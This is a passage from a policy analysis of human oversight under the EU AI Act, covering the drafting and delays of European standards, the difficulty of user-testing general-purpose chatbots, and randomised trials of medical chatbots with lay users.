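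Providers can avoid Article 14 by deciding for themselves that a system in a high-risk field does not pose a significant risk, for example because it only supports a human assessment. Laux and Ruschemeier object that automation bias can make the system's output the real decision. The 2026 amendment simplified registration for these systems, but providers must still document their reasoning and show it to authorities on request.

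Data protection law may treat a decision as automated even when a person oversees it. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice looked at whether an automated score had been decisive for the final decision, even though a person had the power to decide otherwise. A bank could therefore comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under data protection law.

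Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the European standards refer to the current state of research on human-AI interaction. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with research on automation bias and other biases. The most demanding version would require testing every oversight arrangement for automation bias, which they expect legislators and standards bodies to find too expensive. A cheaper version would be a checklist of causes and remedies, verified by psychologists.

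### How a standard gets its legal effect

Whether this proposal could work depends on how Europe makes its standards. The Commission sends a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Experts in their joint AI committee, JTC 21, write a draft. Anyone can then comment through a national body during a public enquiry, and the national members normally hold a formal vote on the final text. The Commission then assesses the standard and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The standard creates a presumption of conformity only once it is cited. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission can withdraw the citation.

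The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) lists ten subjects, including human oversight. For human oversight, the Commission requests only specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 14. An earlier passage refers readers to the human oversight section for requirements on sector-specific rules, but that section contains none. The drafters therefore had to decide whether loan officers and control-room operators need different kinds of oversight. For all ten subjects, the Commission requests testing methods and "objectively verifiable criteria" where they apply.

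In a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how it will assess the resulting standards. Its checklist calls for wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices and for tests that others can reproduce. Requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of a company. About a dozen officials applied the checklist to all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with their level of technical detail, their scope and structure, and how they fitted together.

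So far only EN 18286, on quality management, has completed the process. Its public enquiry ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 (adamleonsmith, *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*). CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*, 2026), and the Commission announced its citation on 19 October (Ingenieros.es, *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*, 2026). The standard supports Article 17, which requires providers to have a system for managing compliance. A provider can follow it and gain the presumption of conformity with Article 17 without showing that anyone can oversee its product.

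### Could a standard refer to current research?

Laux and Ruschemeier's proposal fits awkwardly into this process. In its request, the Commission tells drafters to take account of the state of the art, but defines this as consolidated findings that practitioners accept as good practice. It adds that this need not include the latest research if that research is still experimental. Much of the work on how people use AI is still experimental.

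Research on explanations shows the practical difficulty. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from explanations in their 2024 analysis but some benefit in their 2026 analysis. A provider that had to follow the latest research might have removed its explanations after the first analysis and restored them after the second, though the two covered different kinds of AI. Two inspectors could also disagree about which analysis represented the state of research, and the Commission's checklist is meant to prevent that kind of arbitrary choice.

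Including deployers would be harder still. The request covers Articles 9 to 15, 17 and 43, but not Article 26, so these standards cannot give a deployer such as a bank a presumption that its overseers are competent. The checklist's preference for requirements on products is another obstacle, because such requirements suit a stop button better than oversight, which depends as much on the people doing it and their working conditions as on the machine.

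A standard could avoid much of this by requiring a test and leaving the choice of remedy to the provider. Suppose the provider of the loan system finds that officers catch 80% of planted errors when they review 20 applications an hour, but only 50% when they review 60. It could write a limit of 20 an hour into the instructions, which Article 26 obliges the bank to follow. The test would then affect the bank's working conditions even without a standard for deployers. The bank might object, because Article 26 also protects its freedom to organise its own resources to carry out oversight measures, but it would at least have to explain why it had ignored the limit.

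The people who design such a test would still need research on which conditions make overseers miss errors. A standard could list those conditions, much like the checklist Laux and Ruschemeier suggest, and standards bodies could update the list periodically. Providers would then have a fixed text to follow between revisions.

### What the oversight draft contains

The draft standard on human oversight is prEN 18229-3 ("prEN" marks a European standard that is not yet final). It began as part of a broader trustworthiness framework. StandICT.eu's *Provide comments on WD prEN AI Trustworthiness Framework* (2024) reports that national experts received a working draft of the whole framework on 12 November 2024 and had four weeks to comment. The oversight part became a separate project in March 2026 under the title "Transparency and human oversight", according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026),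 a page from Serbia's standards body, ISS. The title no longer included "transparency" when the draft reached public enquiry that summer.

*AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards body DIN, is the German edition of the draft standard. DIN sells the draft but publishes its table of contents for free. The draft is about 29 pages long and is mainly for providers of AI systems in any sector.

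The draft standard begins with risk. One clause covers the time available to react, which was eight minutes in the waterworks example. Others cover overloaded overseers and cases where nobody could intervene in real time. Bainbridge wanted an automatic response in a similar case, when failures unfold within seconds.

The draft then sorts oversight into three categories: reviewing a system's decisions afterwards, stepping in when an alert sounds, and monitoring the system continuously. A loan officer who reviews last week's decisions can take her time, but some of the harm may already have happened. Someone who waits for alerts depends on the system to detect its own mistakes, and someone who watches continuously has to stay attentive while almost nothing happens.

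Further clauses deal with measures that the provider leaves to the deployer, including limits related to the remaining risk. The draft has separate functions for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for bringing the system to a safe state. For remote biometric identification, it covers the independence and competence of the people who check matches. Independence matters because a second reviewer adds little if she makes the same mistakes as the first.

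The draft standard's most important clause for human factors is titled "Automation bias and human factors". One part covers awareness and another is called "Testing for automation bias". Article 14 mentions only awareness, so a duty to test would go beyond its wording and address Laux and Ruschemeier's worry that providers will just issue a notice.

How much it would add depends on what counts as a test. A provider could plant errors in realistic work and count how many of them representative overseers miss, or ask a few employees whether they felt inclined to trust the system. Both parts of the clause fit on one page, along with the start of the next clause. That is enough room to require a test, but not to specify the users, tasks, failures, time limits and pass marks in the detail the waterworks example needed. By comparison, the clause on biometric identification is about two pages long.

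The British edition came out on 30 July 2026, according to BSI's *BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and the German one followed on 7 August. DIN accepted comments until 7 October. BSI's public page showed four comments early in the enquiry, but that doesn't indicate the final number across Europe. The committee must now deal with the comments before CEN and CENELEC can adopt the standard.

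### Who writes the standards

JTC 21's working group on foundational and societal aspects is responsible for the oversight draft. StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* names three experts who worked on it with support from its EU-funded fellowships: Patrick Bezombes and Enrico Panai from France, both listed as convenors, and Eva Marečková from the Czech Republic. Most of the other participants are hard to identify. CEN and CENELEC's code of conduct forbids experts from revealing one another's affiliations without consent, and their online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert.

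Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, complained to the Ombudsman in July 2025 that large technology companies dominate the work and that the public cannot see whom the experts represent. The Commission replied that companies have technical knowledge the committee needs and are the main users of its standards. It also cited a questionnaire from March 2025 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21. The Commission has no official figures of its own, and a headcount does not show who writes the most or has the most influence.

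Four EU-funded organisations represent small businesses, consumers, environmental groups and trade unions. The consumer body, ANEC, has experts in every working group, while the environmental body mostly follows from a distance. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads a task group on inclusiveness and takes part in technical discussions. Their budgets for standards work are modest. ETUC receives an average of €366,000 a year from the EU for all its standards work, including AI.

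None of this shows whether the committee includes human factors specialists. The questionnaire covered nationality, gender and the interests people represent, among other things. The Commission describes its own ability to assess the standards in terms of expertise in AI and standardisation, and doesn't mention human factors. Someone from a trade union or a university may know a great deal about how people work with machines, but the affiliation doesn't guarantee it. CEN and CENELEC could settle the question by publishing the professional backgrounds of the people who wrote the clause on testing for automation bias, without having to name their employers.

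In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. She concluded that the Commission reviews the substance of standards before approving them, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more transparency.

### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

The Commission first requested the standards in May 2023, before the AI Act was final. By September 2024, CEN and CENELEC were reporting significant delays. The Commission replaced its request on 23 June 2025 and set a new deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. The new request gave the two bodies two months to submit an updated work programme, so the plan and the finished standards were due at almost the same time. The request itself expires on 28 February 2027, but that date does not extend the deadline for the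 standards.

The delays affected the whole family of standards. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* shows that the part on logging entered its enquiry in May 2026, more than 15 months after the February 2025 target. The draft on risk management, which the oversight standard has to fit, was not ready until December 2025, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026).

In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to speed up the work (CEN-CENELEC, *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). The measures let small groups of experts finish the most delayed drafts, and let a standard skip the separate formal vote if national members approved it at the enquiry stage.

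The objection to such shortcuts is that they give fewer people a say. A small drafting group can work faster partly because fewer members are there to disagree, and without a formal vote, national members lose a chance to reject changes made after the enquiry. These losses matter more when outsiders already have trouble finding out who is drafting. However, the Commission reports that the length of standards work is one of the main obstacles for groups such as ANEC and ETUC, because taking part for years is expensive.

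The measures came too late to keep the original timetable. Most duties for high-risk systems, including human oversight, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Parliament approved a postponement on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. The resulting regulation is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, nine days before the old deadline. Because of these four dates, accounts differ about when the EU adopted it.

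The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the signed version of the same regulation, lists late standards, late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities among the reasons for the change. The deadline for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as grading loan applicants, is now 2 December 2027, 16 months later than before. The deadline for AI in products covered by other EU safety laws is now 2 August 2028, a year later than before. Machinery will instead have equivalent requirements under its own law by the same date.

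The amendment also allows the Commission to limit the AI Act's requirements where another product law gives equivalent protection. A law that required manufacturers to test devices with users might qualify on human oversight, but only if the test showed that people could both operate the device and catch the AI's mistakes.

The postponement will affect some products for much longer than 16 months. A provider that lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the system's deadline can normally keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties until it significantly changes the design. For example, a bank could buy a loan-grading system in 2029 that nobody had tested for effective oversight, because the provider first sold it in November 2027.

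### Do the standards come too late?

Vatn and Myklebust wrote in May 2026 that existing standards on human factors and AI were too limited. Two months later, the oversight draft entered its enquiry with a clause on human factors, which narrows the gap, at least on paper. But a clause of less than a page cannot replace the detailed procedures that makers of medical devices follow, and the draft has no legal effect yet. Vatn and Myklebust suggested that companies use an existing readiness scale such as ANSI/HFES 400, which still makes sense because a provider developing a product now cannot wait for the final text.

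Hancock, a human factors researcher, makes a more basic objection: standards come too slowly to matter. The timetable partly supports him. More than three years passed between the Commission's first request and the enquiry on the oversight standard. EN 18286 took almost nine months from the end of its enquiry to the announcement of its citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the oversight standard in early July 2027, more than four years after asking for it and four months after the current request expires. The Commission would probably have to extend or replace the request first. Meanwhile, AI products have gone from chatbots that answer questions to agents that can work for hours on their own, and the Commission has not yet requested any standards for the general-purpose models behind them.

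But a standard published in July 2027 would still come five months before the duty applies to loan grading and the other listed uses. Providers would have little time to recruit overseers, run a test and fix any problems found, though they could start with the draft. The standard would be in time only because legislators postponed the deadline, which has already delayed the protection that overseers are supposed to give.

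Speed also matters less for some requirements than for others. A rule about the position of a stop button may be out of date before the Commission cites it, but a rule that representative overseers must catch planted errors would apply to a loan-grading system in 2023 and to an AI agent in 2027, with different errors and time limits. In 1983, Bainbridge described the main reasons why supervisors miss failures, and those reasons still apply even though control rooms have changed. prEN 18229-3 could remain useful through several generations of AI if it requires a serious test, but Hancock's objection will be much harder to answer if it mostly describes interfaces and training material.

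Further delay is possible, especially if national bodies disagree about the comments or the Commission finds the draft too vague. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to write "common specifications", its own alternative to harmonised standards, but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. It also said it could issue guidance to fill the gap. If neither the standard nor guidance is ready by 2 December 2027, the duty of oversight will still apply, and each provider will have to decide what "effectively" means.

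## Why user requirements are hard to write for general-purpose systems

The provider of a loan-grading system knows that loan officers will use it to judge applications, so it can plan a test of oversight even before anyone settles what "effectively" means. The maker of a general-purpose chatbot lacks this starting point, because the same product may help a pensioner with a tax form and a teenager with a chemistry essay.

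### The argument from context of use

The difficulty amounts to an argument with three premises:

1. Whether a product is usable, and what counts as a use error, depends on the context of use.
2. A general-purpose model has no single context of use.
3. A test with people covers only the contexts it reproduces.

Therefore, no single test can show that a general-purpose model is safe and usable.

For usability, premise 1 is true by ISO's definition. Use error is a looser concept, because it can occur when a result surprises only the user. Someone who pastes a confidential contract into a chatbot, believing that nobody else can read it, may have made a use error even if the provider never thought about contracts. Some faults also matter in almost every context, such as a stop button that doesn't stop an AI agent. Testers can check the button once, but a working button doesn't make the agent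 usable for any particular job.

Premise 2 is true of a model, which has no users until someone builds a product on it. It is only partly true of a chat product in its default form. The provider knows that people will type or speak in ordinary language, mostly alone and without training. It designed the screen they will see and can learn from its logs what they ask. Users and their goals vary widely, but the rest of the context is fairly well defined, so a provider could sensibly test whether untrained people notice a warning in the chat window.

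*AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) objects to the label "general purpose". A language model will respond to any prompt, but judging whether the response is useful takes a lot of knowledge of the context. The paper limits the useful applications to areas such as entertainment, art and programming help, which is much too narrow for the models of late 2026. Its point about context is still correct and supports premise 1.

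Premise 3 needs some care, because testers always generalise from the cases they test. The 17 patients who tried the ID-Cap represented everyone who might take it. A kitchen knife is also a general-purpose tool, but nobody tests it on every vegetable, because cutting works in much the same way each time and the user can see when the blade slips. Generalising from one use of a chatbot to another is riskier. For example, a good cook may spot a bad recipe from a chatbot but accept bad tax advice that it words just as confidently.

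The argument counts against relying on a single test, but a set of tests could still support fairly strong claims about the uses it covers.

### Six difficulties

Many of the tasks people bring to general-purpose systems are open-ended. Testers of an infusion pump know what rate the nurse should set, so they can mark each attempt right or wrong. When a tenant asks a chatbot to help with a letter about damp in her flat, there is no fixed sequence of steps and no single correct letter, and she may decide halfway through that she would rather move out. Testers could still define some serious failures, such as a letter that admits she owes rent when she doesn't, but they would have to do so separately for each kind of letter.

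An answer that suits an expert may mislead a child. A nurse who asks about paracetamol knows that a child's dose depends on body weight, but a twelve-year-old looking after a younger brother may not. They would probably also word the question differently. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), a paper on evaluating the safety of language models for real users, includes instructions for writing beginners' questions. The instructions exclude jargon such as "Roth IRA" (an American retirement account) and questions that assume the person has already started a complex process. Testers who write only the questions they would ask could miss what beginners get wrong. Explanations don't necessarily help, because some users may not understand a technically correct one, as Vatn and Myklebust point out. A device maker can recruit 15 people from each group of users, but a chatbot's provider often can't tell which group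 a user belongs to.

Products may change faster than anyone can test them. If a provider updates its model every six weeks and a user test takes twelve weeks from recruitment to report, the results apply to a model that is two versions old. An update may also remove a behaviour that nobody had thought of as a safety feature. If the old version usually prompted users to say how long a fever had lasted and the new one doesn't, some users will never mention it. Vatn and Myklebust recommend that AI specialists work with users throughout a system's life, which would mean a permanent testing programme instead of one final test.

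Companies that build on a model may change it further. *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Feakins et al., 2026) explains that companies deploying language models in cars may once have controlled the whole design, but now usually have to integrate off-the-shelf components and have limited ability to make targeted changes to a model. The paper also cites a 2023 finding that fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) can have unintended consequences even when the data seem harmless, such as mathematical symbols. A carmaker that fine-tunes a model on polite customer conversations therefore can't assume that the developer's user tests still apply. If its own tests reveal a problem, it may not be able to fix the model.

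Testers cannot write a task for a use they have not thought of. Suppose a widower gives a chatbot his late wife's messages and asks it to reply as she would. Testers who had planned for homework, emails and recipes would have no similar task and no clear idea of what a bad outcome looks like. But a provider should not be able to claim that every use it neglected was unforeseeable. A company that releases a fluent, patient chatbot can predict that lonely people will confide in it. The AI Act makes a similar distinction. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that providers have to assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

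Finally, users often can't judge the output. A woman who asks for a translation of a lease she can't read will be as satisfied with a bad translation as with a good one, so testers need a translator to mark the result. Sometimes experts can't judge the output either. Narrow products have this problem too, but it is more common with general-purpose AI because people often use it for things they don't know about. Laux and Ruschemeier observe that a design that encourages over-reliance is not a reason for classifying a system as high-risk under the AI Act.

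### How many tests would it take?

Suppose a provider tries to test every combination of 20 common tasks, five groups of users and three interfaces (phone, laptop and voice). With 15 people for each of the 300 combinations, one version of the product needs 4,500 participants, and a new version every month would need 54,000 a year. If each person did six tasks, 750 people would be enough for one version, but by the sixth task they would know the product better than a new user does.

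Testing 4,500 participants would prove little, since even a test in which 15 people make no errors rules out only error rates above about 18%. This is a bigger problem than cost, which a company with hundreds of millions of users could afford. Testing in all 24 official EU languages would require 24 times as many participants, and 20 tasks would still cover only a tiny part of what people do with a chatbot.

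The provider could save a lot by ranking the combinations by risk. A child who asks about medicines by voice would come near the top, and a professional who drafts a party invitation on a laptop would come near the bottom. The table compares some invented plans:

| Plan | Participants | Error rates excluded if nobody makes an error |
|---|---|---|
| All 300 combinations, 15 people each | 4,500 | Above about 18% |
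| The 30 riskiest, 15 people each | 450 | Above about 18%, in those 30 only |
| The 30 riskiest with 60 people each, plus 30 others chosen at random with 15 each | 2,250 | Above about 5% in the riskiest 30, and above about 18% in the other 30 |
| All 300 combinations, 299 people each | 89,700 | Above 1% |

Testing only the 30 riskiest combinations requires 90% fewer participants, but the ranking may miss dangerous ones. Testers would probably rank "suggest a breakfast" as harmless, although grapefruit can be dangerous with some cholesterol medicines. Adding 30 combinations chosen at random from the other 270 helps only a little. If five of those 270 have a serious flaw, the random selection will miss all five about 55% of the time. Real conversations also move between tasks. For example, a student may ask for help with homework and later bring up their parents' divorce.

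Testing a sample of combinations is more informative if the same flaw appears in many of them, which is likely when one model produces all the answers. An overconfident tone, for example, would probably appear in answers about both tax and medicines. But any shared flaw that testers miss will affect many uses at once. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) tells developers to consider whether correlated failures across high-stakes uses could have severe or catastrophic effects.

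### Who is responsible for a high-risk use?

Suppose a personnel manager pastes 80 CVs into a general-purpose chatbot and asks for the best ten. Sorting job applications is a high-risk use under the AI Act, and the duties for such uses apply from December 2027. Who must meet them depends largely on the system's intended purpose. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act and GPAI* (2025) traces this concept to EU product safety law and finds it an awkward fit for products such as ChatGPT and Copilot, which have no single purpose.

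The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (May 2026) classify a general-purpose system as high-risk if its provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. This applies particularly to uses that are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. A chatbot advertised as a helper for "all your office work" would probably qualify. Its provider would then have to enable effective oversight of uses as different as hiring and marking exams, and would face the problem of the 300 combinations.

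Under the Commission's draft, a provider can't avoid high-risk classification by excluding a use in its terms of service if its examples, product positioning or overall presentation promote that use. The Commission expects providers to describe any limits clearly, concretely and coherently in all their materials. If the terms forbid CV screening but an advertisement shows a recruiter using the system for it, the system is still high-risk. If the provider excludes CV screening everywhere and promotes only other uses, the system would seem to avoid that classification. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) interprets the draft in much the same way and welcomes its clarity.

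The draft is less clear about what happens if the product behaves differently from its documents. Suppose every document excludes CV screening, but the chatbot still ranks the 80 CVs, and the provider's logs record thousands of similar requests a day. A regulator could argue that a product that readily does a job is positioned for it. The provider could reply that the Act defines intended purpose only by what providers write and state. The definition favours the provider's reading, which would let a provider exclude a use in its documents while still letting the product do it.

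If the exclusion holds, responsibility may pass to the manager's employer. Under the amended text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system so that the system becomes high-risk takes on its provider's duties. The rule explicitly covers general-purpose systems. A company also takes on these duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system or substantially modifies one.

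CEE Legal Matters' *How AI's intended purpose could define companies' EU regulatory burden* gives a hypothetical example in which Microsoft forbids the use of Copilot to filter job applications and someone in a company does it anyway. Scannell of William Fry, a law firm, thinks the rule on changing a system's intended purpose could be a "massive time bomb", because companies might become providers without realising it. It isn't settled whether one employee who breaks the terms has changed the intended purpose on the company's behalf.

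As the new provider, the employer would know its managers and the jobs it wants to fill, but it couldn't redesign the chatbot's interface and would know little about how the model works. The 2026 amendment therefore requires the original provider to describe known limitations and failure modes, give the new provider targeted access for testing, and supply enough technical documentation to assess compliance.

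But this duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody is to turn its system into a high-risk one. An exclusion clause can therefore help keep the provider's product out of the high-risk category and also relieve the provider of the duty to help anyone who ignores the clause. It seems fair that a company should not have to support a use it has forbidden, but the employer may then have to show, without any information from the company that made the system, that people can oversee it.

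Article 25 also requires a company that supplies a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing what information and technical access it will provide. A firm that sets out to build a recruitment product under such an agreement should therefore learn about the model's weaknesses, but the manager with 80 CVs would not have one.

The draft guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act. *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The Commission is also preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which could settle whether an employee's misuse is enough. Neither seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

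### Five ways out

One response is to write profiles for common uses. A profile for homework help, for example, could name the age groups, list the most serious errors and describe a test. Developers would then have a fixed set of contexts to test, and schools could compare products. The profile by Barrett and colleagues covers general-purpose models as a class. Developers who follow it should identify reasonably foreseeable uses, misuses and abuses, but they may need further guidance for particular sectors or applications. Its sensible rule for dividing the work is that an organisation should take on the tasks for which it has substantially better information or capability than others in the chain. A model developer might then test for overconfidence, while a school tests whether pupils notice mistakes.

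The best objection to profiles is that developers will prepare for the listed uses and neglect the rest. A chatbot could pass a test of homework help and still respond badly when the student brings up a family crisis. Someone also has to keep the list up to date, which can be slow, as the experience of European standards bodies shows.

In *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024) would instead limit what people may do with a model. They give the example of patients who consent to the use of their medical data for clinical research. Someone could reuse a model trained on those data to score insurance customers or screen job applicants. Anonymising the data doesn't prevent this, because the model still contains the patterns. heise online's *AI models* mentions a company that offers personnel departments software for recognising depressed applicants by their voices.

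Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier propose that developers state a model's purposes in advance and that these limits last for the model's whole life. *KI-Regulierung durch Zweckbindung für Modelle* (2024), a German version of the proposal, adds that the purposes must be compatible with those for which the training data were collected. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier want democratic control over where and how people may use AI, including generative AI. They also argue that the AI Act's risk assessment leaves out the secondary use of models. Article 25 does cover some of these cases, since a company that repurposes a system for a high-risk use becomes its provider, but it doesn't forbid the new use.

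Purpose limits would restore the stated use that older testing procedures depend on. They would work well for a model trained on hospital records. But for a general-purpose model, a purpose like "helping people with text" would permit almost anything, and a narrow purpose would mean the model was no longer general-purpose. It is also hard to judge whether training is compatible with the data's original purpose when the data comes from millions of web pages written for many different reasons.

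Regulators could also wait to see how people use a system, then require the provider to analyse and test a use once it passes some threshold or reports of harm accumulate. The EU already has a limited rule of this kind. The 2026 amendment bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent, and according to the European Parliament the ban has applied since 2 December 2026. It covers systems intended to produce such material. As the European Parliament and Council explain, it also covers systems for which such material is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, if the provider lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent it and to correct misuse that it observes or that others report. A provider that controls its system through a website may have to track misuse, within the limits of privacy law.

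*The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that certain deployers of high-risk systems will have a related duty to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they start using them, and to update the assessment if relevant elements change during use. The Commission is consulting on a template until 15 January 2027.

Of the five approaches, only observation can deal with uses nobody foresaw, but it does so late. If the threshold were 1% of a chatbot's 500 million users, five million people could be using it in a new way before anyone had to test that use. Providers would also have to examine private conversations, which developers can't see when people download a model and run it on their own computers.

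A provider could also restrict what its product will do. If the chatbot refused to rank job applicants, its behaviour would match its terms of service, and an inspector could check this in minutes by pasting in some CVs. The European Parliament and Council list refusal training, filters and usage restrictions among the possible safeguards against sexual images. Such limits would reduce the number of combinations to test.

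However, people can often get round a refusal by rephrasing. The manager could ask for a summary of each applicant's strengths and weaknesses and then rank the applicants herself, but relying on a bad summary carries much the same risk as relying on a bad ranking. Limits strict enough to prevent this would also block harmless requests, such as a student asking for comments on her own CV. Refusing medical questions could also harm people who have nobody else to ask, or lead them to use a product with weaker safeguards.

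The last possibility is to leave user requirements to the regulators of each sector. A medical regulator knows how patients behave and can ask for a test with 15 of them, while an aviation authority can use its simulators. The 2026 amendment takes this approach for machinery but centralises supervision for many other products. It gives the European Commission's AI Office exclusive responsibility for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, except where a specific sector already has supervision.

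A general-purpose chatbot doesn't fit neatly into any sector. One user may ask it about medicine, divorce and a boiler, and the regulator for each area could reasonably consider the product another regulator's responsibility. Sector laws also tend to depend on what the provider intends. For AI in regulated products, the amendment defines a safety function by the purpose the provider determines, and excludes systems that only assist users or add convenience. A manufacturer could therefore call its machine's chatbot a convenience, even if workers relied on it for safety instructions.

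These approaches can be combined, and the objections to one are often weaker when another is in place. A provider could test the riskiest common uses against profiles, restrict its product where the tests go badly, and add profiles when it finds new uses in its logs. Sector regulators could write the profiles for their own fields. Purpose limits fit this arrangement least well, except for models trained on sensitive data that people provided for a specific purpose.

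## Testing general-purpose models with people

Someone has to find out what people do with a particular chatbot, whether the provider tests common uses, restricts its product or monitors the logs. The strongest method is a randomised trial, which gives the AI to a randomly chosen group of participants. Each trial covers only a few of the contexts in which people use a general-purpose model, but researchers have now run enough trials to show what a regulator can and cannot learn from them.

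### Where the medical advice got lost

For their chatbot trial at Oxford, Bean and colleagues had doctors write ten scenarios and agree on the right answers. VentureBeat's *Just add humans* describes one in which a 20-year-old student gets a crippling headache on a night out. It hurts him to look down, an important clue that he has a bleed around the brain. He also drinks regularly and has just finished stressful exams, details the doctors included to mislead.

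The table combines the trial's main results with figures for each model from The Decoder's *AI’s medical skills are stuck behind a human bottleneck* and for the control group from heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*:

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
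| People using one of the models | at most 34.5% | at most 44.2% |
| Control group | 47.0% | about 43% |

Of the three models, Llama 3 was the best at naming conditions and the worst at choosing a level of care, so a single score would have misdescribed its performance even in tests without users. The control group was at least 36% more likely than the chatbot users to name a relevant condition. VentureBeat reports 76%, which is how much higher the control group's odds were.

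The conversations show roughly where the advice got lost. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when given the whole scenario, but in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. Most of this 29-percentage-point drop came before participants had any advice to judge. At most 34.5% of participants then named a relevant condition in their final answer, a further drop of at least 31 points.

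A participant with gallstones, for example, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion and the participant agreed. Bean and colleagues concluded that a medical chatbot for the public would have to ask for missing information itself. This would help, but probably not enough. Suppose GPT-4o's questions had led it to mention a relevant condition in 94.7% of conversations, but participants had still picked out the relevant conditions it mentioned no more often than they did in the study. They would have named a relevant condition in at most about half of cases, hardly better than the control group, which used search engines.

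Ute Schmid of the University of Bamberg told heise online that the scores for the models "alone" are somewhat misleading, because people with expertise probably wrote those queries. She has a point, since the models alone received a doctor's orderly description of the case, and much of the gap reflects the difference between that description and what a layperson types. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this difference the "preformulation gap". Schmid's objection is to the wording of the result, and it supports the trial's conclusion that tests on orderly descriptions provide little evidence about use by the public.

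Other limits are more serious. The Decoder points out that participants used the models through a programming interface, without the background instructions a finished product would include, and that none of the three was a reasoning model. The illnesses were also imaginary, so participants could answer a model's follow-up questions only if the scenario contained the answer.

Bean and colleagues tried two substitutes for real users, exam questions and simulated patients, and both overestimated how well people would do with the models' help. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, the models scored higher on exam questions than participants did with the models' help. The researchers told the simulated patients to use lay language, keep their messages short and avoid medical knowledge, but they still did better than the real participants.

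### Newer models and real patients

Nobody seems to have repeated the Oxford trial with 2026 models. Most newer studies still test models without users. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared GPT-5.5 with two other models on patients' questions about breathing problems. GPT-5.5 did best, but all three models sometimes recommended less urgent care than the patient needed and made major safety errors, especially in acute cases.

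*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* summarises a test in which ChatGPT Health recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, instead of going to an emergency department, for more than half of emergencies. The advice also shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the message said that family or friends had played down the symptoms. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failures are partly due to how testers pose the questions. Neither study had human participants, so the dispute is about which artificial message is more like a patient's.

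Two trials from Google involved people with real health concerns. In *SymptomAI*, Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 13,917 Fitbit users to one of five AI agents that interviewed them about their symptoms. Of these users, 1,228 later reported a diagnosis from a clinician, and a panel of clinicians examined 517 of these cases. The odds that a list of possible diagnoses was correct were 2.56 times as high for the agents as for independent clinicians who read the same conversations.

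This suggests that an agent that leads the interview can get enough information from ordinary people to make a good diagnosis, which is the step where GPT-4o lost 29 points. But the comparison was between agents and clinicians, so it doesn't show whether users understood the diagnosis or chose the right care. The 517 cases also represent less than 4% of the participants, and those who went on to see a clinician and report back may differ from the rest.

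Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, tested whether the design around a model matters. They gave 802 American adults either an agent that guided them step by step in preparing for a doctor's appointment or a chatbot with minimal instructions, both built on the same model. Clinicians who didn't know which one a patient had used reviewed 272 completed sessions and found a 16.6% higher rate of comprehensive preparation with the agent. The reviews left out unfinished sessions, which could make the agent look better than it was if its long list of questions drove some people away. The trial also doesn't show whether either product was better than pen and paper, because every participant was given a chatbot of some kind. Still, a regulator with results for the model alone could not have told the two products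 apart.

Such studies remain unusual. *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, a research review, found that most articles on how the public seeks health information from chatbots assessed the chatbots' output or asked users for their opinions. Users' opinions are a poor substitute for observation here. Yam (2026) reports in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* that nearly all Americans who use chatbots for health find the information helpful, and that most users who received bad advice would have no way of knowing.

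### Can language models stand in for users?

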